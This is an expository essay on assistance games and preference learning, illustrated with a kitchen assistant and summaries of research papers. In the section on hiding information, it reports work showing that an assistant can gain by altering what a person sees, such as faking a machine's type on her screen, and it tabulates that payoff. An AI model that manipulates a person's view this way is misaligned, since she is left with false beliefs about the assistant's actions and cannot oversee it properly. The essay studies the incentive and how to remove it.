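Suppose Ana wants either tea or coffee, a wrong drink costs her 10 points, and a question costs 1 point. If the assistant is 70% sure that she wants tea, making tea without asking loses 3 points on average, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, making tea loses only half a point, so it shouldn't. The two options are equal at 90%. In general, with $p$ the probability of tea, $c$ the cost of asking and $L$ the cost of an error, the assistant should ask only if

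$$\min(p,\,1-p) > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If Ana's answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side becomes $\varepsilon + c/L$. With 10% wrong answers, the assistant should stop asking once it is 80% sure of its guess, instead of 90%. Unreliable answers make a single question less useful, so the assistant acts on its own guess sooner.

That calculation assumes the assistant can ask only one question. If it can ask again after a surprising answer, and Ana's slips are independent, the limit rises to about 84%.

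The limit also depends on how long an error lasts. If Ana would drink the wrong thing for 30 mornings without complaining, the assistant should keep asking until it is 99.7% sure. If she would complain about the first cup, a wrong guess affects only that cup, and the limit stays at 90%.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a similar choice. A robot with a new action to recommend can carry it out, ask the person to decide, or do nothing. If asking doesn't reduce utility and the person always picks what is better for her, a robot that is uncertain what she wants should ask. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain what she wants, it should never ask, because her answer could only make things worse. When asking does reduce utility, a certain robot should never ask even a person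 who makes no mistakes, and an uncertain one should ask only if the expected gain exceeds that loss.

They also simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept a single best estimate of the person's utility never let her decide. It treated that estimate as certain, so it assigned no value to asking.

### What the assistant leaves unresolved

An assistant that asks only when the answer improves its help will often stop asking before it knows which explanation is right. For example, an assistant that only makes drinks has no reason to distinguish H1 (Ana wants tea and is mistaken about the drawers) from H3 (she wants tea and has a habit).

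Now suppose that only these two explanations remain, each with probability 0.5, and that the assistant can also stop her going to the wrong drawer, which would otherwise cost her 20 points over the coming weeks. Telling her where the tea is costs 1 point but works only under H1. Moving the tea to the left drawer costs 4 and works under both. A question costs 1, and another wasted reach costs half a point. If she answers honestly and believes what she hears, the plans cost:

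| Plan | If H1 is true | If H3 is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her and do nothing else | 1 | 21 | 11 |
| Move the tea | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask what she expects to find, then tell her or move the tea | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Tell her, and move the tea if she goes left again tomorrow | 1 | 5.5 | 3.25 |

The plan with the lowest penalty doesn't include a question. The assistant first gives the help that would be right if H1 were true, and Ana's next action shows whether it is. If the penalty for moving the tea were only 2 points, the assistant would move it immediately and never learn whether Ana had been mistaken.

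### Learning first and acting later

Most methods for learning rewards have two stages. An assistant estimates the reward from a person's feedback, then acts on the estimate. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this approach with playing an assistance game. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), credit them with showing that an assistant playing the game can satisfy people's preferences better than one using the two-stage approach.

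In the kitchen example, an assistant that has to finish learning before it acts asks Ana which drink she wants, then starts work. An assistant in an assistance game can fill the kettle first, since both drinks need hot water, and then check the cupboard for coffee. If the coffee has run out, as it does on three mornings in ten, the assistant makes tea without asking. That saves three questions in ten, and the assistant can ask the rest while the kettle boils, when Ana may mind them less.

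In an assistance game, learning and teaching are ways to earn the shared reward, so the designer doesn't have to program either as a separate goal. Emmons and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which neural networks trained on such a game developed ways to share and seek information and to ask and answer questions.

### Acting to teach

A person who knows that an assistant is learning from her may change what she does. Ana might put an empty tea box on the counter where the assistant can see it. This doesn't help her get a drink, so an assistant that assumes she acts only to get one would treat it as a mistake.

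Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work through a case in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

Suppose the robot thinks at first that the wide shape has a probability of 20%, and the person puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, while someone who wanted the tall one could start with either block, so would do it half the time. The probability of the wide shape becomes

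$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2\times 1 + 0.8\times 0.5} = \frac13.$$

The robot still rates the tall shape as more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top instead, the robot would have ruled out the wide shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it, wherever she puts her block. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third.

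Now suppose she knows how the robot learns, and that it sometimes makes mistakes, more often when it is less sure. If she wants the tall shape, she no longer picks her first move at random. She starts on top, because the robot will then be certain of her goal and less likely to make a mistake. A block at the side therefore indicates the wide shape, and a robot that knows she reasons this way can become certain that she wants it after one move.

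Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair for the whole game under two conditions. Each goal must have actions that a person teaching the robot would choose for that goal and no other, and choosing them must not make the task go any worse. The robot can check both conditions quickly when the lists of goals and actions are short. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what to do when one action suits several goals.

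The certainty also depends on the person almost never making mistakes. With their formulas and a moderately noisy robot, a person with $\beta = 5$ who is teaching would raise the probability of the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71. With $\beta = 2.2$, she would raise it to only 0.44, and the robot would still build the wrong shape.

A robot that assumes the person is teaching will do worse if she isn't. Half the people who want the tall shape will happen to start at the side, and this robot will build them the wide one. It will be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the robot that doesn't assume teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier research raised this worry, but argue that a robot that reads actions as signals is still easier to steer, because the person can get either shape if she learns how. Their evidence comes from calculations for the block example, and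 they didn't test any people.

### Hiding information to learn a preference

An assistant that shares a person's reward may still not show her everything. Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes* with her observations if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives her more information.

Emmons and colleagues first give a case where the assistant should let the person see more. An assistant installs some software, which works half the time, and can switch on a log that shows whether it works. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without the log, she shouldn't run the experiment, and she earns nothing. With the log, she runs it only when the software works and earns half a point on average, so the best assistant switches the log on. They prove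 that if the assistant has no information the person lacks, some optimal pair of policies for the two never involves interference.

An assistant that knows something the person doesn't may hide things from her to convey it. In one example, a person picks a software version from a list without knowing which ones are compatible with her other programs. The assistant knows but can't tell her, so it removes the incompatible versions from the list. If it can send messages freely, it no longer needs to hide anything.

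An assistant can also query a person's preferences by hiding information from her. For example, a person might be choosing one of two computers to run a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and slightly about which company made the CPUs. Today both computers are CPU machines, so the assistant would learn only which company she prefers from her choice. Later, it will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. To learn which type she prefers, it can alter her screen so that one of today's machines appears to be a GPU machine, and see which she picks.

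Suppose the right type of machine is worth 10 points to her later and the right company is worth 1 today:

| What the assistant does | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the true list and guesses later | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Alters the screen | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the true list and asks, at a cost of $c$ | 1 | 10 | 11 − $c$ |

Altering the screen loses half a point today, because she gets the right company only by luck, but it gains 5 points later.

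Emmons and colleagues identify two ways to remove this incentive. First, the person could play her half of an optimal pair, for example by choosing the first of today's machines to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU". They consider this implausible, because the players would need to agree on the code and she would have to ignore which company's machine she prefers. Second, both players could be allowed to send messages. A channel from the assistant to the person isn't enough, because she is the one with the missing information.

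Their theorem assumes there is no penalty for sending messages. In the table, asking is better only if the penalty for it is less than half a point. Emmons and colleagues say they have in mind assistants with many decisions to make, where asking about each would be a burden. The incentive to alter the screen could return in such cases.

They call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still have calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. When she sees "GPU", she allows for the chance that it's false. Few people know an assistant's policy that well, and someone who believes whatever the screen shows ends up with a false belief that the assistant caused.

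### People who choose worse with more information

A third reason to hide information appears when the person chooses by the softmax rule. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a person picks one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better.

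With the summary, she compares an average value of 4 with 0. At $\beta = 1$, she picks the better setting 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1, and gets 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore show her the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that a game like this exists for every level of noise.

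The paper explains the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long page, but the page's length doesn't enter the calculation. The summary works because it hides from the person that little is at stake half the time, so she chooses as carefully as if she had 4 points to gain.

The conclusion also depends on treating her departures from the better setting as mistakes. On the economists' reading of softmax, she has private reasons that the assistant can't see, and she rightly follows them when little else is at stake. If we count the value of those reasons, the manual is better for her by 0.14 points. Her choices are the same on both readings, so the assistant can't use them to decide which page to show.

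Emmons and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person chooses among products with two attributes. The person sees one attribute and the assistant sees the other, for some or all of the products. The assistant can pass on its information only by hiding products, which also removes information that only the person has. The more private information the assistant had, the more it gained by hiding products.

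### Helping the same person many times

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game that a person and an assistant repeat for $T$ rounds. In each round, the person learns what she wants for that round and acts. The assistant sees her action but not what she wants, and responds. Both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. They start with no shared language, so they have to work out what her actions mean as they play.

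For example, Ana could put out a red or a blue mug, and the assistant could respond by bringing one of several drinks. Once the assistant has chosen a drink for each mug, Ana picks the mug that gets her the drink she prefers that morning. The assistant's policy is in effect a menu of two drinks.

Choosing the best menu is computationally hard. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed policies would earn, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The paper's algorithms reach this 63%, minus a total shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the two players agree on a code beforehand. Over 10,000 rounds, the shortfall would be about 1,000 or 100, before constants that depend on the number of actions. Because "no regret" here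 is measured against the 63%, a pair that could have earned 0.9 per round may still settle at 0.57.

What the person wants may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. The guarantee fails if her wants can depend on what the players have done. Suppose there are three drinks and two mugs. Whatever Ana wants, some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time, because it could leave out the drink she wanted least often. But in any round, the players can convey at most two of the drinks with probability above one half, since each mug can usually mean only one drink. An opponent who always makes her want the remaining drink keeps their chance of success at or below one half. They then fall behind the best code by at least $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$ of a point per round, however long they play.

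This opponent is a worst case, and Ana's tastes aren't adversarial. Even so, the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant whose help changes what she wants.

### Proposals that people can check

Assistants that write code or text often work by proposing a change, which the person accepts or rejects. Each proposal is both help and a query. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, point out that a rejection has at least two explanations: the person may not want the change, or it may be too hard to check. They model the probability of acceptance as

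$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\,g(d)]\big)}.$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much the change would improve things for the person, and $d$ is how different it is from what she has now. The function $g$ turns this distance into difficulty, $\rho$ is how strongly difficulty puts her off, and $\kappa$ is how decisively she responds.

A very small change reveals almost nothing about $\rho$ because anyone can check it, and a huge one reveals little because everyone rejects it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the proposal that reveals most about $\rho$ is one that she will probably reject. In their illustration, each step of change adds 1 to the value, and difficulty grows with the square of the number of steps. She is equally likely to accept or reject a change of two steps. By their formula, the most informative change is about three steps,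 which she would accept 17% of the time.

For each possible proposal, their program considers how the user might respond and what it would propose next. They tested it on simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumed. In one task, the program had five proposals to lead a user to her preferred end of a branching path. When large changes were hard to check, it succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for a program that also learned about the user but looked only one step ahead, and 99% for one that already knew the user's preferences and limits. When changes were easier to check, planning ahead gave no advantage.

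A second task allowed only two proposals. The program always began with one that was worth little in itself but revealed what the user wanted, and it reached the user's preferred goal 81.5% of the time. A version that planned equally far ahead, but ignored what it would learn from the first response, never began with such a proposal and reached the preferred goal 55.5% of the time. The other goal was nearly as good, so the average value to the user differed little: 4.73 for the first program and 4.54 for the second, out of a possible 5.

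### What the person has to know

In all of these games the person knows her own reward. Benavoli and colleagues let her choices be noisy, but this noise averages out if the assistant asks often enough. Repeating the question doesn't help when she is wrong about her own taste, because she will give the same answer each time. If Ana has never tried either of two new teas, and has a 20% chance of naming the one she would like less, then $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in the rule for asking. Letting her taste both teas would inform both her and the assistant.

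Most of the games also assume that both players start from the same prior, which matters when the person has to predict how the assistant will interpret her. The block example doesn't depend on this assumption, because when slips are rare enough, a person who is teaching uses the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one whatever the robot believed at first. In other games the best signal may depend on the prior, so players who disagree about the prior could give the same signal different meanings.

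In the games with partial observation, Ana can be wrong only by bad luck, because the games assume that she knows the dynamics. Suppose she puts the tea on the left every evening, and one night in ten someone moves it. In the morning she is 90% sure that it's on the left, and the game can represent the mornings when she is wrong. But it can't represent an Ana who thinks her coffee pot never fails when it fails half the time.

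To include her, we have to give the person a second hidden parameter, $m$, for her own model of the world: her starting beliefs, what she thinks actions do, and how she interprets what she sees. The assistant needs a joint prior over $\theta$ and $m$, and a planner that predicts her actions from both. It then chooses its own policy $\pi^A$ to solve

$$\max_{\pi^A}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,m}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,x_t,a_t;\theta)\;\Big|\; x_t \sim \pi(\cdot\mid \text{what she has seen},\theta,m),\; T\Big].$$

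The person chooses actions using her model $m$, but their outcomes depend on the true dynamics $T$. The assistant is now responding to someone who may be planning for the wrong game, so the two no longer form an optimal pair. Her behavior is also ambiguous again, because different combinations of goal, belief and planner can explain it.

The rule about letting the person decide changes when she may have false beliefs. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure which drawer Ana should open, and there is a 30% chance that she is mistaken about what the drawers hold. If the assistant decides for her, it will be wrong 20% of the time. If she decides, she will be wrong 30% of the time, even though she reasons perfectly from what she believes. If the assistant first tells her what is in the drawers, and one mistaken person in ten ignores it, she will be wrong only 3% of the time. Telling her also gives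 her a chance to object if the assistant is wrong. The robot of Benavoli and colleagues couldn't make this comparison, because it learns a single utility for each action, which combines what the person wants with what she believes.

None of the five papers models a person with false beliefs about the world in general. Emmons and colleagues come closest, with a person who takes what she sees at face value even when the assistant has altered it. In the software list this does no harm, because the versions she can still see are the compatible ones. Other false beliefs affect the results differently:

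| Result | Does it survive a false belief? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on asking | Yes | The false belief adds to the chance that her answer misleads |
| Leaving harmless ambiguity unresolved | Yes | It follows from maximising expected reward |
| No need to hide information if the assistant knows nothing extra | No | The proof needs her to use the extra information correctly |
| No need to hide information if both can talk | Only if the assistant does the acting | She can still say correctly what she wants, but may act on it wrongly |
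| Certainty after one teaching move | No | She may send the wrong signal, and the robot will be certain of the wrong goal |
| Learning from rejected proposals | Not without a new parameter | The program takes her mistake for dislike or difficulty |
| Guarantee for repeated games | Only the assistant's half | Her half needs her to know how actions lead to rewards |

The assistant's half of the repeated game still works because it uses no model of Ana. The assistant keeps a separate record, for each thing she might do, of which responses have earned the most reward. Suppose she keeps asking it to bring her what is in the left drawer, because she wants tea and thinks it's there. The assistant will find that she is happier when it brings tea, and will start doing so without ever learning what she believes. This works only if it sees the true reward after each round, and if what she wants and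 asks for doesn't change in response to its help. If it treated a patient's feeling better as the true reward, for example, it would keep bringing her a drug that made her feel better while harming her.

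## When the assumed explanations are wrong

An assistant that scores queries uses its list of explanations both to choose what to ask and to interpret the answer. If the true explanation isn't on the list (statisticians call this *misspecification*), both steps can go wrong, and the choice of queries can hide the mistake.

Suppose the assistant considers only H1 (Ana wants tea and is mistaken about the drawers) and H2 (she wants coffee), and thinks they are equally likely. The true explanation is H3, which it hasn't thought of. Ana wants tea and knows where it is, but still reaches left nine times in ten out of habit. The assistant can show her the drawers either as usual, with the tea on the right, or with the drinks swapped, and then watch where she reaches.

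With the usual arrangement, each reach to the left multiplies the odds of coffee by 9. With the swap, each reach to the left multiplies the odds of tea by 9. The two queries always have the same expected information gain, so a small difference in effort decides between them. Swapping the drinks is more work, so the assistant leaves them where they are every time. The table shows what it would conclude after ten answers, and what other choices would have led to:

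| Ten queries | Ana's reaches | Odds | Probability of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All usual | 9 left, 1 right | 43 million to 1 for coffee | 0.99999998 |
| All swapped | 9 left, 1 right | 43 million to 1 for tea | 0.00000002 |
| Five of each | All left | Even | 0.50 |
| Five of each | One slip, during a swap | 81 to 1 for coffee | 0.99 |
| Five of each | One slip, in the usual arrangement | 81 to 1 for tea | 0.01 |

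Ana behaves the same way throughout. The assistant's conclusion depends on which query it repeats, or on when she happens to slip.

A real assistant wouldn't show Ana the drawers ten times, because after two reaches to the left it is 98.8% sure that she wants coffee, and either query is then worth only 0.03 bits. If its list also covers how she takes her coffee, it next asks about milk, a question worth about 0.5 bits. Ana can answer because she drinks coffee now and then. The assistant keeps learning about her taste in coffee without testing whether she wants coffee.

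### Informative but unrepresentative

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the general problem with a learner that mistakes the curve $y = x^2$ for a straight line through zero. If the learner can measure anywhere from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, measuring at the far end reveals most about a line's slope, so it measures at $x = 1$ every time and settles on a slope of 1. Measurements spread evenly over the range would give a slope of 0.75 and a mean squared error of 0.0125, compared with 0.0333 for measurements only at $x = 1$. A learner that assumed the right curve could measure only at $x = 1$ without losing accuracy.

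In linear models like this one, the best sequence of measurements doesn't depend on the results, so even a very surprising result wouldn't change what the learner measures next. Sloman and colleagues found that the bias grows as the model gets worse and shrinks when the model assumes noisier data. They saw the same pattern in a simulated experiment on learning preferences. But assuming more noise only makes Ana's assistant grow confident more slowly. If it assumed she slipped 30% of the time, the same ten answers in the usual arrangement would still give odds of about 880 to 1 for coffee.

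Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error into three parts. If $f^*$ is the truth, $\bar f$ the best version of the assumed model and $\hat f$ the version that the learner ends up with, then

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f-f^*)^2=\mathbb{E}(\bar f-f^*)^2+\mathbb{E}(\hat f-\bar f)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f),$$

where the averages run over the situations that the learner will face later. For the straight line, the parts are 0.0125, 0.0208 and 0. No choice of data can reduce the first. The second tends to be smaller when the queries resemble the later situations. The third can be negative in nonlinear models, when the data push the model in the opposite direction to its own bias.

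Tang and colleagues therefore add terms to the score that favour representative queries and queries with this corrective effect. In their experiments, the new score beat scores based on information, representativeness, or both. But when Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, tried it on a drug-dosing problem with a wrong model, its error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it out of their main chart for that problem.

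### How far a wrong model of a person can mislead

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a slightly wrong model of a person leads to a large error in the inferred reward. For any continuous-action task and any set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose most likely actions are the ones observed, and whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model in every state and for every reward. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction makes the observed actions, and almost no others, far more likely under one particular reward. This hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it changes which reward the observed actions support.

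This person is contrived, and Hong and colleagues also give conditions that exclude such cases. A single reward must fit the data best, and the log-probability of each action must be strongly concave in the reward's parameters $\theta$, with a curvature of at least $c$. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then

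$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's true policy $\pi^*$ is from the assumed one, $\tilde\pi$. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. A simple navigation task violates the second condition, so an assistant can't assume that the condition holds.

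Researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and tried to infer the landing pad's position from the imitator's behaviour. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards the imitator, the error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps. This is encouraging, but the researchers had to infer only one number, and they improved the model by mixing in the imitator itself, which was the correct model. Someone who adds the wrong bias to a model may not see the same improvement.

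Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a bleaker conclusion. They object that most real tasks don't have a unique best-fitting reward, and that a small distance between parameters can conceal opposite preferences. Their own measure compares how two rewards rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. They prove that the softmax model $f$ tolerates a person who follows another rule $g$ only if

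$$g(R)=f(t(R))\quad\text{for every reward } R,$$

where $t$ changes each reward by no more than the error we are willing to accept. In other words, the person must behave exactly as a softmax planner with slightly different wants would.

An assistant that assumes the wrong noise level $\beta$ passes this test, because it misjudges how strong the preferences are but not their order. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown this. An assistant that is wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics fails, however small the mistake. Skalse and Abate prove that in both cases no error limit below 0.5 is guaranteed to hold, and two rewards that differ by 0.5 are almost unrelated.

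A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an assistant to accept a loan that the person would usually decline. Suppose Ana can take 100 points now and give back 112 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loan is worth $100 - 0.9\times112 = -0.8$ to her, so she usually declines. An assistant that assumes 0.91 concludes from her choices that the repayment costs her only 110.8. If it later plans for her with the correct 0.9, it values the loan at +0.3 and takes it. In the example with the coffee flask and the fresh pot, where the rewards were 1 and 2, the same error would change the inferred value of fresh coffee by about 1%.

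The result is alarming mainly when large gains and losses nearly cancel, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards might avoid the problem. Their measure also ignores scale, so someone who barely prefers tea and someone who barely prefers coffee count as complete opposites, even though they behave almost identically and serving either the wrong drink does little harm. Hong and colleagues' bound is probably the better guide for an assistant that knows which few features matter to Ana, but the worst case is hard to dismiss if the assistant allows any reward.

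Ignoring ordinary biases can do harm too. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that treating them all as noisily rational hurt the inference far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An assistant that assumes the person is noisily rational would infer that the nearby reward is nearly as good. If the assistant knows about a mistake, it can often allow for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* gives a case where an observer recovers the right reward from a person who misreads what they see, because the observer knows how they misread it. *Supervised Reward Inference* instead learns to predict reward directly from behaviour, using tasks with known rewards, so it relies on an assumption about how similar the tasks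 are rather than one about how people choose.

### Trusting the model less

Barlas and colleagues propose a different method, which changes both the update and the score. They replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss $\ell$, which measures how badly an explanation $h$ fits the answer $y$ to query $q$:

$$P(h\mid q,y)\;\propto\;P(h)\,e^{-\omega\,\ell_h(q,y)}.$$

The learning rate $\omega$ sets how strongly each answer affects the update. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\omega = 1$, the update is ordinary Bayes. A query's score is still the average change from prior to posterior, but the average now weights answers using the same loss instead of their predicted probabilities. Answers that look corrupted therefore have less influence on both the choice of query and what is learned from it.

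With the log-likelihood and $\omega = 0.5$, each reach to the left multiplies Ana's odds by 3 instead of 9, and the first query's score falls from 0.53 bits to 0.19. The assistant is more cautious, but ten answers in the usual arrangement still give odds of 6,561 to 1 that she wants coffee.

Barlas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, with a correct model, with outliers in the data, and with a wrong assumption about the noise. The method helped mainly when there were outliers. In a task of locating two hidden signal sources, it predicted better than standard design when outliers were present, but standard design did about as well when only the noise model was wrong. In the drug-dosing problem, the new method did worse than standard design when the model was correct. In the problem closest to Ana's, where a simulated agent chose between baskets of goods, $\omega = 0.6$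 gave low errors in all three conditions. The researchers used a different learning rate for each problem, and few methods exist for choosing one before collecting data.

None of the tests left out the kind of explanation that Ana's assistant lacks. Some versions of the method could make that failure harder to detect, because they give less weight to answers far from the model's predictions, and those answers may be the only sign that an explanation is missing. An assistant that uses these versions should keep the original, unweighted answers for its checks.

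### When asking changes the answer

Even a complete list of explanations can fail if the query changes the person, as when a mistaken Ana is shown the drawers. Practice can also change a person. Hong and colleagues simulated players who were still learning Lunar Lander, while the observer assumed near-perfect play. The further a player's behaviour was from that standard, the larger the error in the inferred landing spot. If every query also gives the person practice, the observer has to model early answers with a different planner from late ones.

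Merker and colleagues' robot included explanations in its queries, and it learned more from people's answers as a result.

Ana may also say yes just to please the assistant. Suppose she does this 30% of the time when it asks "Would you like tea?", and otherwise answers correctly 90% of the time. A tea drinker then says yes with probability 0.93 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.37. A yes multiplies the odds that she is a tea drinker by about 2.5, instead of by 9 as it would if she never answered to please, but a no still divides them by 9. The assistant can therefore learn more by asking about each drink on different days and giving most weight to the refusals.

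A question can create a preference too. If Ana has tried neither of two new teas, she might name one almost at random and then stick to it because she remembers choosing it. Her answers would be as consistent as if she had always had that taste. Researchers studying many people could detect this by asking a random half to choose first and comparing what the two halves drink later. When there is only one person to ask, the assistant should again let her taste both teas before asking. If it has already asked, her preference may be real by now, but it doesn't show what she would have wanted if she hadn't been asked.

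### Checking the list

The first check is to predict an answer before seeing it. In their quiz experiments, Gautheron and colleagues used a program that recorded the probability of a correct answer before the participant responded to each question. They sorted these predictions into eight equal ranges and compared the average prediction in each with the share of correct answers. Halfway through both experiments, the two matched well. In the first experiment, the model's predictions were slightly underconfident, which suggested that the model needed an extra parameter for how sharply each question separates strong participants from weak ones.

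Ana's assistant would pass this test for the wrong reason. If it only used the usual arrangement, it would predict "left" about 90% of the time and be right. It should reserve a different kind of query, such as the swap, for testing rather than use it to choose between explanations. Once Ana has reached left twice, the assistant gives an 11% probability that she will go left after a swap. If she goes left three times in a row, it has seen an event it gave a probability of about 1%.

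Next, the assistant should repeat an early query to find out whether Ana has changed. With 10% slips, two answers to the same query differ 18% of the time even if nothing has changed, so one reversal is weak evidence of change. Three reversals in a row would be hard to explain as slips. An assistant that chooses queries by information gain will rarely repeat one once it is confident, so repeating has to be a rule.

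The assistant should also draw some queries, perhaps one in five, at random from the situations in which it expects to help, because random queries can test situations that a confident assistant would never choose. When the model is right, random queries reveal less than chosen ones. In simulations with real answers, Gautheron and colleagues' adaptive quiz kept 96% of the information from 15 questions while asking 9.6 on average, and the same number of random questions revealed less.

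Once the assistant has varied answers, it can test whether every explanation on the list predicts badly. Bayes' rule only compares the explanations with one another, so it can't show this. Suppose Ana goes left in all ten of the mixed queries. H1 and H2 each give that sequence a probability of $0.9^5\times0.1^5$, or about 6 in a million, while a fair coin would give it about 1 in a thousand.

A simple safeguard is to add the coin to the list of explanations as "none of these", with a prior of 1%. The coin's probability is 63% after the ten mixed answers, but 0.05% after ten queries in the usual arrangement with one slip. The safeguard works only if the queries differ enough for the listed explanations to fail.

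The last step is to add explanations and repeat the checks. A habit of going left gives the ten mixed answers a probability of 0.35, so even with a prior of 1%, its posterior probability is above 99%. But the assistant wrote that explanation after seeing the answers, and could have written one to fit any others. The explanation needs to be tested on a new prediction, for instance that Ana will take tea in the strange kitchen with glass-fronted drawers. Some rival explanations, such as the unnoticed pleasure in reaching, will make the same prediction whatever the assistant asks.

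### A program that revises its own model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate part of this. Their program uses a language model to suggest what a person might believe or want and to estimate how probable each action would then be. It starts with as few mental variables as possible and scores the model $M$ by

$$U = -H(\text{answer}) - \alpha\,|M|,$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each. If the score is too low, the program adds the variable that raises it most, such as a goal or a belief. If that doesn't help enough, it looks one step further back in the story.

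In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her knowledge. The first model leaves out what she does next and gives even odds on whether she thinks they are fresh. The program then adds her goal and her action. She starts arranging the roses in a bouquet, so she probably thinks they are fine.

Across five sets of questions about mental states, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it runs on. With models that the researchers specified by hand, the average was 82.7%, so choosing the variables automatically lowered the average by only 1.8 points.

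However, the score favors models that make confident inferences, and a wrong model can be very confident. Ana's first two reaches to the left would leave little uncertainty, so AutoToM wouldn't revise its model. It also can't add habits as a variable, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes overlooks a relevant variable. An assistant could keep this kind of search but score each model by how well it predicts the held-back answers.

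### When to stop, and what to do about a tie

Gautheron and colleagues stopped the first experiment for each participant when the best question's expected information gain fell below 0.04. Ana's assistant would stop after two answers under that rule, nearly certain of the wrong drink. A low score shows only that the listed explanations agree about what comes next. The assistant should stop when all of these hold:

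- No remaining query is worth what it costs her, by the threshold for asking in an assistance game.
- At least one explanation has predicted the held-back and random queries about as well as it claimed to.
- Her answers to repeated queries haven't drifted.

If the first condition holds but either of the others fails, it should look for new explanations. If it finds none, it should admit that it doesn't understand her behaviour and leave the decision to her.

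Several explanations may still fit equally well when the queries end, which matters only if they call for different help. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) states that most reward-learning methods then pick one reward that fits and act as if it were true. The paper proposes instead choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

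Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to Ana, the wrong one 0, and a tray with both 0.8, because she doesn't like waste. Bringing one drink could lose 1 point, while the tray loses 0.2 whichever she wants. If the assistant were 90% sure she wanted tea, bringing tea would lose 0.1 on average, but an assistant following the worst-case rule would still bring the tray. The rule makes most sense when the 90% comes from the prior alone, or when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. When the evidence is good and the choice is as minor as a cup of tea, it is better to minimize the average loss.

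The worst-case guarantee also assumes that the true reward is among those that fit, so it can fail if the list leaves that reward out. The tray happens to work under H3 as well, because it puts both drinks in front of Ana with no drawer to reach for. The assistant may learn from the cup she picks up what it didn't learn from watching her reach ten times.
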